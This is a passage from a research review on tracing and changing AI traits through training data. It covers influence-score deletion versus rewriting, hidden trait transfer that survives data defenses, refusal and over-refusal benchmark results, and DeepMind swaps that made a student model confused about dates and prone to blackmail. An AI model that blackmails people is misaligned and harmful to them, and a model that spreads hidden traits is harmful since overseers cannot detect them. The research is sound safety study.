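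The same problem can arise with ordinary text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model pretrained on a billion tokens of web text. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. This comparison changes both the unit of text, from documents to tokens, and the intervention, since a penalty pushes the model away from a token whereas deletion only withholds it.

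In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through hidden signals in training data, depends strongly on the training method. A Qwen 2.5 model named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it did so 50.4% of the time with a LoRA of rank 32 and about 10% with rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. At rank 32, for example, the rate was 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Many trait experiments use LoRA, including the rank-64 one by Rosser and Lee, so hidden signals remain possible there, but they are a weaker explanation for fully fine-tuned models.

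Subliminal learning with numbers also generally requires a teacher and a student that started from the same weights. OLMo 3 doesn't share its weights with QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1, which wrote the SFT responses. Google DeepMind likewise treats its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initial weights.

However, less unusual signals can pass between model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher model's favorable attitude passed to unrelated models through ordinary-looking answers and generally survived 11 data-level defenses, including paraphrasing every answer. The strength of the effect depended on the share of such answers in the training data rather than their number, as expected if the trait depended on an average. So a trait can pass through neutral-looking text even between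 models without a shared starting point, and different initial weights are only weak evidence that no hidden signal exists.

### Rewriting the selected examples

Deleting an example removes its effect on the model, but rewriting its response also trains the model toward something else, which is a much larger change. In the illustration with 10,000 preference pairs of strength 1, deleting 2,300 pairs leaves the average strength at 1, but reversing them lowers it to (7,700 − 2,300) / 10,000 = 0.54. This would explain why reversing preference labels did more than deleting the same pairs in Goodfire's experiment on harmful compliance.

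Luo and colleagues made the comparison on the 1,600 examples at each end of their influence ranking for abstention. Deletion and upweighting had erratic effects on all four models. The researchers then replaced each response with one of 80 varied sentences that decline to answer. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | All data unchanged | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
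|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end raised abstention by 2 to 16 points more than rewriting random ones did. Replacing the responses with compliant ones lowered abstention. The effects also grew as the researchers rewrote more examples (800, 1,600 and then 3,200), whereas deletion and upweighting showed no such trend.

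The bottom-ranked examples had the larger effect in three of the four models. These examples should discourage abstention, so there was the most to change in their original responses. In one example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response gives a confident comparison. Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with the new responses, using the original model's gradients and curvature, and found that the scores of the bottom-ranked examples had changed sign.

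Both ends of the ranking contain many questions with no reliable answer. Rewriting the selected examples therefore paired refusals with prompts that resemble the test questions, which probably explains much of the advantage over random examples. This also fits the narrow range of the effect. Abstention rose on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds Luo and colleagues used to compute the scores. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often raised abstention less than rewriting random ones.

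Resemblance isn't the whole explanation. On the smallest model, the researchers selected the examples that a probe rated as most unanswerable. Replacing the responses in these examples with compliant ones worked about as well as doing the same to the influence-selected examples. But replacing the responses with refusals did little, probably because many of them already contained a refusal. TRAK, gradient similarity and training loss also did worse than influence scores. Influence scores without their sign did nearly as well as signed ones, which suggests that the ranking mostly identifies where new responses will have an effect and is less informative about what the old responses did.

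The results for refusing unsafe requests support the ranking less well. The table gives the OLMo 2 7B model's safety scores (higher is safer) after rewriting 1,600 examples.

| Benchmark | All data unchanged | Refusals in top-ranked | Refusals in random | Compliance in top-ranked | Compliance in random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.792 | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| DAN | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.673 | 0.567 | 0.520 |
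| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.758 | 0.445 | 0.573 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.514 | 0.677 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Writing refusals into the top-ranked examples gave scores 1.5 to 8.5 points higher than writing them into random ones. Deleting random examples changed these scores by up to 5 points, so the smaller advantages may be due to chance. Writing in compliant responses greatly lowered scores in both random and top-ranked examples. In random examples, they lowered the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as in top-ranked ones, and they lowered the DAN score further than in top-ranked ones. The ranking made a clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

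The refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Rewriting the top-ranked examples reduced it from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples reduced it only to 0.504.

A successful rewrite does not confirm the influence scores, because deletion and upweighting, the tests closest to what the scores predict, mostly failed. Matlin and colleagues likewise treat removing, reweighting and replacing data as separate counterfactuals. The experiment does show that rewriting examples can change a behavior even when deleting the same examples changes almost nothing.

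### Swapping the teacher's responses

Google DeepMind found the same contrast without using influence scores. After finding that Gemini's responses caused date confusion and blackmail, the researchers looked for the prompts that mattered. They used a model to label the 10,000 prompts by features of the responses, such as whether either teacher mentioned a date (734 prompts) or played a role (540 prompts). They then trained the student model on several mixtures for each group.

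Training on Gemini's responses to only the date prompts, with the original OLMo data everywhere else, was enough to produce date confusion. When the researchers did the reverse, using the original data for the date prompts and Gemini's responses everywhere else, the trait disappeared. The role-play prompts gave the same pattern for blackmail. The date prompts are 7% of the data and the role-play prompts are 5%. Yet when the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's responses on the rest, both traits stayed almost as strong as before.

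When the researchers mixed Gemini and OLMo responses at random, date confusion changed roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini responses. Swapping a random 7% of responses would therefore have produced only about 7% of the difference in date confusion between the two teachers, whereas swapping the responses to the date prompts produced nearly all of it. This suggests that the date prompts were the right examples, even though deleting them failed to remove the confusion.

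Blackmail is a weaker case. Far fewer Gemini responses were enough to produce it, and almost every group of prompts the researchers tried affected it. Even Gemini's responses to 89 prompts about safety, less than 1% of the data, increased it. The role-play prompts are therefore one of several groups that can produce blackmail. These results are preliminary and come from an informal research update, and the effects may partly reflect variation between training runs.

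Date confusion probably persists after deletion because the other 9,266 responses still lean toward doubt, perhaps in milder forms. Without the date prompts, the model has only those responses to generalize from when a user gives it a document from 2026. After a swap, it also has 734 examples of another model treating such documents as ordinary. Google DeepMind compares the swap to activation patching, an interpretability method that replaces an internal activation with one from another input. The literature on that method advises against simply setting activations to zero. Unlike deletion, a swap also keeps the prompts and the amount of training the same.

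### What a null result leaves open

If a removal test has enough statistical power and a working positive control, a null result shows that the model does not need the deleted examples to acquire the trait, given its starting point and the rest of the data. This is enough to tell a developer that this filter will not help. It does not show that the examples had no effect on the trait, that the ranking was wrong, or that the trait is diffuse. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to retrain on three further changes to the data:

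1. Replace the responses of the top-ranked examples with those of a model that lacks the trait, and do the same for an equal number of random examples.
2. Replace all responses in this way.
3. Keep the original responses but train only on prompts unrelated to the trait, such as coding problems.

| Explanation for the failed removal | Top-ranked or random responses replaced | All responses replaced | Unrelated prompts only |
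|---|---|---|---|
| The selector found the wrong examples | both have the same effect | trait disappears | trait disappears |
| Many examples teach the same thing | top-ranked have the larger effect | trait disappears | trait disappears |
| The starting model has the trait | neither has an effect | trait remains | trait remains |
| Hidden signals run through all the data | both have the same effect | trait disappears | trait remains |

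Each row of the table has a different pattern, but a real trait may have several causes and fall between rows. The table leaves out cases where removing a group of examples has a different effect from the sum of their individual effects. To test for these, researchers could delete the examples in batches and recompute the scores after each batch. If this works better than deleting by a single ranking, interactions between examples were part of the problem.

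Two of the three changes require a substitute model that answers about as well as the original teacher. Otherwise the trait might fall only because the student became a worse assistant. Including the two deletion conditions and a model trained on all the data, the design has seven conditions, and training twelve models for each takes 84 runs.

Google DeepMind made the first two changes for Gemini, but the researchers guessed the groups of prompts and did not use a selector. Rosser and Lee made the third change for OLMo 3. Rosser and Lee's model validated feelings less after training on code alone, so its starting point and hidden signals explain only part of that habit. The untested step is to rewrite the replies in the 2,500 top-ranked documents so that they no longer validate feelings, and compare the result with the same rewrite of 2,500 random documents.
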